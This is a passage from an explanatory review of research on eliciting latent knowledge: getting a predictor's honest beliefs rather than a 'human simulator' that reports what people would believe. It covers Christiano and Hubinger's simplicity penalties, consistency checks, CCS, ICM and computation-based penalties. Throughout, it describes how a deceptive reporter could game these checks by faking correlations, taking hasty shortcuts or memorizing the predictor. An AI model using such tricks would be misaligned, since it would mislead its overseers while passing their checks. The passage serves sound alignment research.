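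This produces only a tie, so Christiano adds labels from a more careful process that can catch mistakes in a simpler one. A model of the simpler process then no longer fits the labels. He hoped that training could do the two-stage search efficiently, but thought it fairly unlikely that the specific details would hold up.

Hubinger worked with Christiano on the proposal, and *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021) describes several problems with it. Some come from the test that the two heads agree. In effect, the test can impose any condition on a model's remaining parameters, using only as many bits as it takes to describe that condition. In a rival model, it could require a logically consistent world model, or require that one part of each training example predict another. These conditions could save a large part of the trillion bits, far more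 than the 10,000 bits at stake over language.

The honest model can add the same conditions to its own test, but the savings in bits may overlap. Suppose a world model good enough to predict the training examples must already contain people who speak correctly. Requiring the heads to agree then rules out very few of the remaining models, so it saves too few bits to offset those needed to specify the honest head.

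Hubinger considers this close to fatal for the original version and tries running the test on all possible inputs instead of the training examples. But people can't answer every possible question correctly, so the two heads should only have to agree on questions that the people in the model ought to understand. The model can then pass the test by describing people who understand nothing, which Hubinger calls the "rocks for brains" problem. These simulated people cause trouble even if they don't fit the training data. If a very simple description of people already passes the test, passing it provides little information about how real people use language, and the savings disappear.

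A model could also describe people who avoid complicated situations. No training example shows what somebody would do after living for a million years, and describing it correctly might take many bits. A model in which nobody chooses to live that long fits the data with fewer bits. Hubinger suggests not letting training adjust the world to make agreement easier. One version of this doubles the relative penalty for avoiding an event, though some events might still be worth avoiding. For the "rocks for brains" problem, he suggests defining a set of questions about basic facts without referring to the human model, and thinks this might not be very hard.

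### What counts as simple for a neural network

These calculations count bits as if training searched for the shortest program. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters instead, and the result can depend on how complexity is measured for those adjustments. In his version for neural networks, Christiano models the bias of training as a penalty on the squared distance the parameters move from their starting values. Moving a parameter by one unit adds $1^2 = 1$ to the penalty, but moving it half a unit in each of two stages adds only $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. A model therefore benefits from dividing its description evenly between the stages, which the honest model can't do if its second stage has to contain only the model of people. If the penalty is on the absolute distance, both options add 1, and the honest model no longer has this disadvantage.

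Hubinger finds it very unclear whether a real network's bias resembles the squared penalty, and he doesn't think the absolute penalty is a good model either. He does accept that networks are biased toward simple functions. Simple functions correspond to more of the possible parameter settings, so choosing parameters uniformly at random favors them.

To predict whether this bias favors the direct translator or the human simulator, a developer would need to know which is simpler for a network that can reuse the predictor's computation. Evidence that networks generally learn simple functions doesn't establish which one that is.

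Which reporter training favors may depend on how the predictor represents people. Hubinger thinks an ordinary preference for simplicity could plausibly favor the two reporters equally, because an honest reporter might reuse what the world model contains about language. But if the predictor represents people as collections of neurons, there may be no convenient account of language to reuse. If it represents their reasoning at a higher level, it will probably include their mistakes, and the simplest way to reuse their language might copy those mistakes into the honest reporter. The same training method could then select different reporters for two predictors that make the same forecasts.

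### Selection rules that ignore the predictor

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, has argued that no penalty can work for every predictor unless it takes the predictor into account. A participant in SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, later extended the argument. It has four premises:

1. Training amounts to a prior over reporters plus labeled data. The data eliminate the reporters that get a label wrong, and the prior determines which of the others training returns.
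2. People can label only a limited number of cases, and they can't tell two situations apart if both look the same to them.
3. Which reporter is the direct translator depends on the predictor.
4. The prior is the same for every predictor.

To support the third premise, the extended version describes two predictors that predict the same footage. One represents the diamond as stolen and a screen as placed in front of the camera, while the other missed the theft and represents the diamond as safe. A reporter that says the diamond is there would be faithful to the second predictor but a human simulator for the first. If two direct translators for different predictors give the same answers on all the labeled cases, a fixed prior has to prefer one of them, and that choice will be wrong for the other predictor.

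One commenter didn't see why a fixed prior would ever return the human simulator. They expected a direct translator for one predictor to produce nonsense when attached to another, rather than a human simulator's answers. This is probably right for most pairs of predictors, and the labels would then rule out the misplaced translator. But the argument works if there is even one pair for which the misplaced translator gives a human simulator's answers.

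A small variation on the vault example provides such a pair. Suppose tampering can hide a real diamond from the camera or make the camera show a diamond that is missing. Predictor A stores two numbers, the first for whether the diamond is there and the second for whether the camera shows one. Predictor B stores the same numbers in the opposite order.

| Situation | Predictor A | Predictor B | Right answer |
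|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, no tampering (labeled) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | yes |
| Diamond gone, no tampering (labeled) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | no |
| Diamond there but hidden | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes |
| Diamond gone but faked | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | no |

The labeled rows are identical for A and B, so a rule that uses only the labels and the reporter has to choose the same reporter for both. But for the latent state "1, 0", the correct answer is yes for A and no for B, so no single reporter can be right for both. A reporter that reads the first number is the direct translator for A and the human simulator for B. A rule that also examined the predictors could distinguish A from B, because A produces its footage from the second number and B from the first.

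A penalty on the length or running time of a separate reporter doesn't depend on the predictor. But if the reporter and predictor share parameters, the penalty can depend on the predictor, because the reporter can reuse part of the predictor's computation without being penalized for it. The argument therefore doesn't apply to every proposal that favors simplicity.

Gao's argument also covers all possible predictors, whereas developers only need a method that works for the ones training produces. If every trained predictor used its first number to represent the diamond, a rule that always read that number would work. Gao suggests two ways the problem might be solvable in practice. Predictors may use concepts close enough to ours that direct translation stays fairly simple, or it may not take many more resources to extend human science until it covers what the predictor knows.

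### When the right translator could be arbitrarily complex

The argument is harder to answer if the direct translator can be arbitrarily complex. There are then infinitely many candidates, and because their prior probabilities must sum to one, a sufficiently complex translator gets a prior probability close to zero. The data would have to rule out every simpler candidate, and a developer who could produce such data would more or less know the right translator already.

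Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, therefore looked for a limit. He measures how accessible a fact is by the program that recovers it from a record of the predictor's computation. If the program has length $K$ and runs for time $T$, its score is

$$K + \log_2 T,$$

and a model has "L-knowledge" of the fact if some correct program has a score below $L$. A program of length 6 that runs for 8 steps scores $6 + 3 = 9$. The logarithm means that doubling the running time costs only one more unit of length. The program also has to be correct in every case where it claims to have an answer, since otherwise a program that always outputs yes would count as knowledge whenever the answer was yes.

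The SERI MATS version uses these scores to find an upper limit for a single question. It splits the question into simpler ones until the predictor represents each answer directly, then adds up the work of putting the answers together. For example, if finding the diamond takes a program of length 4 that runs for 8 steps, finding the vault's boundaries takes length 3 and 8 steps, and comparing them takes length 2 and 16 steps, then the total length is 9 and the total time is 32 steps. The score for "Is the diamond in the vault?" is therefore at most $9 + 5 = 14$, though a cleverer program might score lower.

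A limit for each question doesn't give a single limit for all questions, because people can always ask a harder one. Christiano would narrow the task to what the predictor uses to lower its loss. The SERI MATS version argues that this could leave out too much. For example, once a screen covers the camera, events behind the screen may stop affecting the forecast, but the owner still wants to ask about them. The SERI MATS version settles for a reporter that answers a finite list of questions honestly, which could be enough for an owner who mainly wants to know about one diamond.

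A limit leaves only finitely many reporters, but the prior still has to pick the right one for each predictor. The SERI MATS version discusses getting around this by giving the people who write the labels so much help that any simulation of them would exceed the limit, and it describes several difficulties with this approach. A simulator might reach the same conclusions with less computation than the people used, so a developer wouldn't know how much complexity the extra help had added. Other reporters could match both the direct translator and the simulator on simple cases but neither on complicated ones. And if people could already answer the question by a process more complex than direct translation, it isn't clear why they would need the reporter.

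## Requiring the answers to be consistent

The owner of the vault can also compare a reporter's answers with each other. She doesn't have to know where the diamond is to notice that two answers contradict each other, so she can check cases that nobody can label. If the human simulator failed such a check and the direct translator passed it, she could add a penalty for inconsistency to the training loss.

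Consistency can mean several things. Logical consistency applies to each case separately, and a reporter violates it by answering both that the diamond is on the pedestal and that it is in the robber's pack. Agreement with trusted probabilities applies to the pattern of answers over many cases. If people are confident that objects usually stay where they are, the reporter's answers shouldn't describe diamonds that keep jumping from shelf to shelf. Continuity means that very similar cases should get nearly the same answers.

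### Contradictions within one case

The owner of the four-state vault could ask "Is the diamond there?" and then "Is the diamond gone?", and reject any reporter that gives the same answer to both. All four translators that fit the labels can pass by giving the opposite answer to the second question. Harder questions don't help much against the human simulator, because it bases every answer on one set of probabilities computed from the human Bayes net, and probabilities from a single net always obey the laws of probability.

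Logical checks can eliminate a reporter that answers each question by a separate rule, since it might get every labeled case right but contradict itself on the others. But the simulator's answers describe what a sensible person would believe, so they can be consistent even when they are false.

### A correlation that people can recognize

Checks across many cases are more likely to expose the simulator, because it answers each case separately. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Over some range of plans, there is a 1% chance that the vault stops him and a 1% chance that someone tampers with the camera to hide the theft. Some of these plans share an innocent-looking feature X, such as repeatedly accessing a certain place in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that accessing that place can corrupt the camera,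 so it puts the chance of tampering at 49% when X is present. People can notice X but don't understand its significance, so they keep their estimate of tampering at 1%. The predictor and the people both put the chance of a successful defense at 1%.

Suppose tampering and defense are independent in both models. The camera shows a diamond if either happens. For plans with X, the predictor assigns a probability of $1 - 0.51 \times 0.99$, or 49.5%, to a diamond appearing on the screen, while the human net assigns $1 - 0.99^2$, or 1.99%.

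The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities of 49% for tampering, 1% for a successful defense and 0.49% for both. The human simulator combines the predictor's footage with people's explanations of it. When a diamond is on the screen, tampering and defense each have probability $0.01/0.0199$, or 50.3%, in the human net, and the probability that both happened is $0.0001/0.0199$, or 0.5%. Since a diamond appears in 49.5% of cases, the simulator's overall probabilities are 24.9% for tampering, 24.9% for defense and 0.25% for both.

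Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for both. In a footnote, they multiply the probability of tampering by how often the diamond appears safe, but 0.5% seems to be the figure before multiplying. The correction slightly strengthens their point. If the simulator's two events were independent, they would occur together in 6.2% of cases, about 25 times as often as they do.

The factor of 25 is the predictor's probability of a diamond on the screen divided by the human net's probability, $r = 0.495/0.0199 \approx 25$. The simulator takes people's probabilities for tampering, for defense and for both, and multiplies each by $r$. For tampering and defense to stay independent, the probability of both would have to be multiplied by $r^2$, so the simulator's value is too small by a factor of $r$. If people expected a diamond on the screen more often than the predictor did, $r$ would be below 1 and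 the correlation would be positive. The owner can therefore compare the two forecasts and decide in advance which kind of correlation to penalize.

To apply the check, a program runs the predictor on many inputs. For each input, the reporter answers whether the plan has feature X, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. The program counts how often each of the 16 combinations of answers occurs, and people judge how plausible the frequencies are.

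Tampering and defense may not be independent. For example, the vault might have the resources for only one of them. If they never happened together, the direct translator's figures would have a correlation of about −0.10, still much weaker than the simulator's correlation of about −0.32.

### Faking the right correlation

A reporter can avoid this penalty without becoming honest. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns entrants about this in general, because its reviewers are likely to imagine a model that chooses its output to minimize whatever loss the entrant proposes. Christiano had made a similar point in 2021. Let $r(p,\omega)$ now be the reward that people give for reported beliefs $p$ after seeing footage $\omega$. Requiring certain events to be independent might rule out the human simulator, but training could still produce a reporter that outputs

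$$\arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,[\,r(p,\omega)\,],$$

which are the beliefs that will earn the most reward on average, whether or not they are true.

Christiano and colleagues describe how such a reporter could work. It starts from the human simulator's probabilities and finds two events whose correlation will seem suspicious, given some feature of the case. It predicts the direction of the correlation, then shifts the probabilities the opposite way without changing what they imply about the footage. It repeats this for enough pairs of events to lower its loss.

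In the tampering example, the footage fixes only how often neither event happens. If a reporter gives probability $t$ to tampering and $d$ to defense and treats them as independent, it needs $(1-t)(1-d) = 0.505$. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation:

| Reporter | Tampering | Successful defense | Both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0 |
| Human simulator | 24.9% | 24.9% | 0.25% | −0.32 |
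| Adjusted simulator | 28.9% | 28.9% | 8.4% | 0 |
| Reversed account | 1% | 49% | 0.49% | 0 |

The adjusted simulator removes the correlation by answering "both" in 17%, instead of 0.5%, of the cases where the diamond appears safe. It still reports a successful defense about 29 times as often as the predictor predicts one.

The reversed account shows why agreement with trusted probabilities may not be enough to identify the direct translator. The reversed account matches people's estimate that tampering is rare when X is present, but not their estimate that the vault rarely stops a robber. The direct translator matches the second estimate but not the first. The footage proves that at least one estimate is wrong, but it doesn't show which. An owner who trusted her tampering estimate more would choose the false account.

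Such a reporter may even seem more consistent than the direct translator. People's beliefs contain systematic mistakes, so accurate answers will sometimes look implausible to them, while a reporter whose answers are fitted to what people find plausible can adjust for those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether this problem makes methods that rely on consistency unworkable.

They suspect that some way of cheating nearly always exists. Otherwise, the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. But people usually find that several consistent accounts fit what they have seen, and choose among them using other preferences, such as one for simple explanations. The Alignment Research Center adds that when tampering is possible, the observations do not determine many facts, including whether tampering is happening.

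A way of cheating might still take too much computation for training to favor it. To fake the right correlations, a reporter needs information about the errors in people's forecasts. It could get this information from a model that is only somewhat better than the human one, instead of running the enormous predictor on many inputs. Suppose the human net has size $N$, the intermediate model has size $2N$ and the predictor has size $10^{12}N$. Errors that the intermediate model finds in people's forecasts are probably real, and the reporter can run it many times with less computation than direct translation takes.

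Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is far from conclusive, and they find a reason for hope in the theory of computation. A weak verifier can check many more claims by questioning two powerful provers who can't communicate than by questioning one, because the two have to keep their answers consistent without either knowing what the other was asked. A reporter is in a similar position if it doesn't know which other cases the owner will compare with the present one. There are so many possible comparisons that answering honestly might take the least computation. *Prizes for ELK proposals* gives consistency checks as an example of how someone might make the loss hard to game.

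Honesty wouldn't have to be the best strategy. If the best-scoring reporter used direct translation as one step and added some tricks, it would still contain the translator the owner wants. She could then look for a translator that scores well when combined with those tricks, and use it without them. But she generally won't know the tricks in advance, and having people search for them would require something like imitative generalization.

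### Nearby states and small changes

The owner might compare two nearly identical plans that both involve tampering, where the tampering is visible on film in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case is probably simulating a person. However, *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a counterexample in which successful tampering does not resemble clumsy tampering that people could recognize. The owner would then have to look for similar cases in the predictor's latent states instead of in the plans.

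Sam Marks proposed a method of this kind in the Alignment Research Center's contest. In one scenario, a robber blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond, and does it faster on each attempt, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames. What happens in the room is almost the same as on the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts but reports that the diamond is safe on the tenth. Marks proposed penalizing a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. For example, a program could find pairs of cases with similar latent states and add to the loss whenever the reporter's answers for a pair were far apart.

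This penalty doesn't favor the direct translator in the four-state vault. Two states are neighbors if they differ in only one of the two facts, so there are four neighboring pairs. The translators $d$, "$d$ or $t$", and "$d$ and not $t$" each change their answer on two of the four pairs, while "exactly one of $d$ and $t$" changes on all four. The penalty would eliminate that last translator and leave the direct translator tied with the human simulator.

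The penalty could also favor the simulator, depending on how the predictor stores information. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, the predictor represents the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the list but may reverse its meaning, so the direct translator's answers change a lot while the simulator's may not. A developer could train the predictor to use a more continuous representation, but one may not exist. Even in ordinary physics, a small change in a ball's momentum can greatly change where it is a few seconds later. The Center hasn't found a definition of continuity under which the direct translator reliably does better than the simulator.

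Christiano considered a related condition on the intended map $c$ in 2021. In his example of the cat and the hacked camera, a perfect hack has neighboring cases where the hack is slightly clumsier and people can see that something is wrong. The intended map sends all of these cases to "fake". The indirect map, which goes through the footage, sends the visible hacks to "fake" but the perfect one to "real".

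He wasn't sure that continuity was the right property, so he also considered changes that people can describe in words, such as rotating the camera a little to the left. Let $f'(t,s')$ be the result of making change $t$ to history $s'$ in the AI's model, and $f(t,s)$ the result of the same change in the human model. The map should then satisfy something like

$$c\big(f'(t,s')\big) = f\big(t,\,c(s')\big).$$

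Making a change and then translating should give the same result as translating and then making the change. Suppose the diamond is gone and a picture of it hangs in front of the lens, and let $t$ be "take away anything in front of the lens". If we apply $t$ first, the AI's model has an empty pedestal in plain view, which both maps translate as "gone". If we translate first, the indirect map gives "the diamond is there, with nothing in front of the lens", and applying $t$ to that changes nothing, so the diamond is still there. The indirect map fails the test because the two orders give different results.

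The test requires knowing $f'$ in advance, but people don't know which change to the predictor's variables corresponds to taking away a picture. If training has to learn $f'$ along with the map, it can produce an $f'$ that fits the indirect map. In this example, $f'$ could leave the picture where it is. The footage would then still show a diamond after the supposed change, both orders would give "the diamond is there", and the indirect map would pass. Christiano found the approach appealing, but this problem kept him from making it work.

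### Picking out a concept by a few facts

Consistency could also make the direct translator shorter to describe, which matters if training prefers short descriptions. Christiano first asked whether the proposal to make the direct translator "pay for itself" would work for mismatched world models. The honest model has to specify $c$. Its rival has to specify the human world model instead, but requiring that model to agree with the AI's model about the footage can save bits. People may have arrived at their world model by looking for simple models that forecast well. If so, the rival's description is about as short as possible, and Christiano saw no comparable way to shorten the description of $c$. He thought the rival could easily have the shorter description, although he wasn't confident in the argument.

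Christiano and colleagues later suggested a shortcut for $c$. Suppose the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks. A developer might need an enormous list of quark arrangements to define a diamond. Instead, she could specify a family of functions that classify arrangements, along with a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle. A program then searches the family for a function that satisfies the facts. If a few facts are enough to pick out diamonds, the function should also satisfy everything else people know about them, and the developer can use those other facts to check the result.

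However, the search may find the human simulator's concept. People believe that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, so "whatever a person would take to be a diamond after seeing the footage" fits these facts as well as real diamonds do. The family would have to exclude that function and still have a short description. Christiano and colleagues propose using training to search for a suitable family instead of designing one by hand, but they don't know whether one exists. They are more hopeful about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, which would require looking at the predictor's computation as well as the answers.

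### Searching a language model for something like truth

Researchers have tried consistency checks on real language models, sometimes without any labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to find a feature that is consistent in the way truth should be.

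The method turns each yes-or-no question $q$ into two statements. For "Are cats mammals?", $x^+$ is the question followed by "Yes" and $x^-$ is the question followed by "No". The language model processes both, and the probe turns the activations for each into a probability that the statement is true. Before this, the program subtracts the average activations for all the "Yes" statements and all the "No" statements from their own groups, so that the probe doesn't simply detect which word came last. The loss for one question is

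$$L_{\text{CCS}}(q) = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The left-hand term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the other term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of $0 + 0.25$. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of $0.01 + 0.04$, and probabilities of 1 and 0 have a loss of 0.

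Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2%, excluding one model that had trained on most of the sets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrong answers. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8% on the same model, which suggests that the model's activations contained right answers that it wasn't giving.

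The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", because swapping "yes" and "no" throughout leaves the probabilities just as consistent. Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever interpretation was more accurate. They suggest that conjunctions could show which interpretation is right without labels, because "A and B" can't be true more often than "A".

### Consistent features that aren't knowledge

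The motivation for CCS was that few features of a language model besides truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies it. Any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question $q$, such as 1 if the question contains the letter "k" and 0 otherwise, gives a probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero, the lowest possible value. With the example rule, the probe answers yes exactly when the question contains a "k".

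Another of their theorems covers probes that aren't certain. We can reverse a probe's answer to any question by replacing both probabilities with one minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The new probabilities are exactly as far from adding up to one as the old ones, and equally confident, so we can turn any probe into one that gives whatever answers we like, with the same loss. The proof uses a corrected version of the confidence term, because the original favors probabilities near zero over those near one.

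These theorems show that such probes exist, but those probes may not be linear, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had the language model Chinchilla classify film reviews as positive or negative, with a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", added to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods had been fairly accurate on the original reviews, but the added words reduced their accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. The other two methods and many of the CCS probes learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed".

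They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, who "thinks it's positive" or "thinks it's negative" regardless of the review. The methods learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a further experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly about companies, but didn't give her opinion on the case at hand. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies, while remaining fairly accurate about everything else. The other unsupervised methods were mostly accurate in this experiment, and the distractions had less effect on a model with additional training to follow instructions.

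Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe that predicts Alice's answers might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, instead of reading a representation of her beliefs. Either way, the probe satisfies the consistency loss without tracking the truth.

The consistency loss may not have contributed much to the original results. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, does not use consistency, yet it made much the same predictions as CCS when applied to the differences between the two statements' activations. Emmons had earlier found PCA about 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

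A more demanding test could include conjunctions, probabilities and chains of reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem there, because a capable language model has to represent what other people believe, and a reasonable person's beliefs are consistent too. Burns had suggested that only a few features would pass, so someone could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because predicting text from the internet may require representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. They also describe a critique by Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), who found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method has found truth.

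Labels can help rule out some of these features. A probe trained on correct labels did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, where the random words and Alice's explicit opinions were unrelated to the right answers. If Alice had been right in every labeled case and wrong only in unlabeled ones, like the human simulator in the vault example, labels and consistency together would not have distinguished her opinion from the truth.

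### Labels that predict one another

CCS compares each statement only with its own negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compare labels across a whole data set. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels $D$ with the highest score on

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

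$P_\theta$ is the language model's probability for label $y_i$ on example $x_i$ given all the other labeled examples, and $\alpha$ sets how much this probability counts. $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions among the labels, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without this penalty, the method could give every example the same label, since each label would then be easy to predict from the others.

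Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds a set gradually. It starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new set if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the set anyway, but less often as the search continues. It can correct early mistakes by returning to earlier examples.

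Wen and colleagues then trained or prompted models with these labels. On mathematical solutions and common misconceptions, the results matched those from the correct labels. On judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, ICM's labels gave better results than labels from paid human annotators. They also used ICM to train a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, without any human labels. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

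One of their tasks is closer to the owner's situation because people are bad at it. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model has to say which one the man is more likely to have written. Five annotators averaged about 60%, while ICM reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. A method that only reproduced people's guesses would have scored much lower. But the blog posts weren't written to deceive anyone, and the researchers could confirm the 80% because the bloggers had stated their gender, whereas the owner has no record of what happened behind the picture.

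Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task they designed to be impossible. In each pair of poems, they counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but they told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's idea of a good poem. ICM can find a concept that the model already uses readily for the task, but that may not be the concept the developer means.

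*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains the success of methods like ICM by treating coherence as a form of simplicity. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviors, so the most coherent behaviors have the shortest description when the pretrained model serves as the code. For example, if the model assigns each of 1,000 labels a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, describing the list takes about 152 bits, compared with about 737 at a probability of 0.6. The paper argues that the pretrained model is the best available measure of simplicity because it comes closest to the distribution that produced the data.

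On this account, preferring coherent answers has the same weakness as other simplicity penalties, because a model trained on human writing may need fewer bits to encode what people would say about the vault than to encode the true answers.

### Tests on less convenient data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because their data sets contained no feature more prominent than truth, had equal numbers of true and false examples, and included only questions the model could answer. They built data sets without these advantages and tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. They didn't test ICM itself, but they included a method that uses less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it. Earlier work had found that this method's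 labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

Canavan and colleagues first added misleading features to pairs of mathematical solutions. Adding a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. They suspect that the character's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more prominent in the model's activations.

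Naming the right feature in the prompt often didn't help. On statements from a fact-checking website, almost every method gave labels that matched the political leaning of a statement better than its accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The exceptions combined the results of many PCA probes. On comments from a news site, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, most methods gave labels that matched toxicity about as well or better.

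Another test used sequences of computer commands, some malicious. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, none of the methods that learned from those examples scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labeled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model, since the lack of malicious examples didn't affect it. With the smaller model it scored only 0.67, so a developer can't assume that a probe trained on labeled easy questions will work on hard ones.

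The methods were also too confident about questions without a factual answer. They were tested on a mixture of mathematical solutions and political value judgments, where a good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. The mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation in every method's scores, close to the 50% expected if a method were equally confident about both. The two kinds of example looked very different, so some methods may have been responding to that difference. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture was unrealistic.

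They also tried combining many probes, and training one probe on both a consistency loss and labels from an easy task. Each combination helped in some tests, but none worked reliably. The researchers knew this only because they had the correct labels for every test. A developer who uses these methods because nobody can supply correct labels may not discover a failure until it has done serious harm.

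## Tying the translator to the predictor's computation

Consistency checks test only a reporter's answers, and a human simulator can learn to give answers that pass. A developer can also examine how a reporter computes its answers from the predictor. The direct translator uses the predictor's representation of the diamond, whereas the human simulator uses the predictor's representation of the footage. A condition on this computation might therefore distinguish the two reporters even where their answers agree.

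### Answering before the footage is ready

A predictor that works forward in time computes the footage last. Suppose it takes 10 steps to work out that someone has tampered with the camera, 40 to work out that the diamond is gone, and 100 to work out what the footage will show. The direct translator can answer after 40 steps, but the human simulator has to wait for all the footage in case it contains a clue. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that rips on camera after he has left. The simulator can't tell what a person would conclude until the predictor has worked out whether the rip will be visible.

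They therefore consider penalizing a reporter for all the computation that produced the variables it reads. Alone, this penalty would favor reporters that read only the predictor's inputs and recompute the rest, so it also has to count the reporter's own steps. Their code does this by giving the reporter the random numbers from which the predictor builds its latent state, instead of the latent state. The reporter then has to recompute any variable it uses, so an ordinary time penalty counts both that computation and the reporter's other steps.

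In the counterexample, the predictor can compute what a person will believe before it computes what is true. A robber first makes the camera show a diamond no matter what, and he will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After 10 steps, the predictor has computed that the owner will think the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter could report that the diamond is safe as soon as the predictor has computed either that it is safe or that a person will believe it is. This reporter would finish 30 steps before the direct translator and would be wrong when the robber takes the diamond.

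Training can favor this shortcut only if it saves time on some labeled cases. This could happen if a fault freezes the picture early in a film and nobody touches the diamond. A person who doesn't notice the fault correctly labels the case "yes", and the hasty reporter gives the same answer sooner than the direct translator.

Several entries in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed penalizing a reporter for reading too many of the predictor's variables. The same counterexample applies if the reporter can select variables as it goes along, but if it has to read the same few every time, the direct translator may not work at all. For example, a predictor that stores its knowledge as a list of sentences may put the sentence about the diamond in a different place each time.

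Other entries gave each reporter a random selection of variables, so that some selections might include the diamond but not the footage. Suppose the direct translator needs five particular variables, the simulator needs any one of ten copies of the footage, and each variable has a 50% chance of being selected. Of the selections that include all five, only one in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves out every copy of the footage. If the simulator needs much less than the direct translator, almost every selection that allows direct translation will also allow simulation.

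### Penalizing a reporter that fits many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether the diamond is there, it might check whether the predictor's 38th variable equals its 187th, a check that would give meaningless answers for a predictor that used those variables for something else. The human simulator only has to find the footage, so it works with any predictor that stores footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. This penalty depends on the predictor, unlike a fixed preference for short or fast reporters.

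Nobody can count all those predictors, so the proposed algorithm looks for the smallest one from which the reporter still produces plausible answers. Let $C$ be the size of a predictor or reporter, and let $I(P,f)$ measure how implausible people find the answers that reporter $f$ gives when attached to predictor $P$. The penalty is

$$R(f) = \big[C(P) + I(P,f)\big] - \min_{P'}\big[C(P') + I(P',f)\big] + C(f).$$

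Suppose the actual predictor has size 100, and both reporters give plausible answers with it. The human simulator has size 10 and needs a predictor of at least size 20 to give plausible answers, so its penalty is $100 - 20 + 10 = 90$. The direct translator has size 40 and needs a predictor of at least size 70, so its penalty is $100 - 70 + 40 = 70$. The direct translator has the smaller penalty even though it is four times as large. The measure of plausibility must include how often the reporter describes various events. Otherwise, the smallest acceptable predictor would be one that predicted with certainty that nothing interesting would ever happen.

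A bad reporter can get around the penalty by memorizing the predictor. It compares the predictor it is attached to with its memorized copy, then gives the human simulator's answers if they match and nonsense if they don't, so it works with exactly one predictor. In the example above, memorizing the predictor would raise both its size and its penalty to 110, so training would still select the direct translator.

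But suppose the predictor has size 15. The memorizing reporter then has size 25 and a penalty of 25, while the direct translator's penalty is still at least 40, because subtracting the minimum cannot bring the penalty below the reporter's size. In general, the direct translator has a higher penalty than the memorizing reporter if it is larger than the predictor and the human simulator combined, as it can be for large patterns in the Game of Life.

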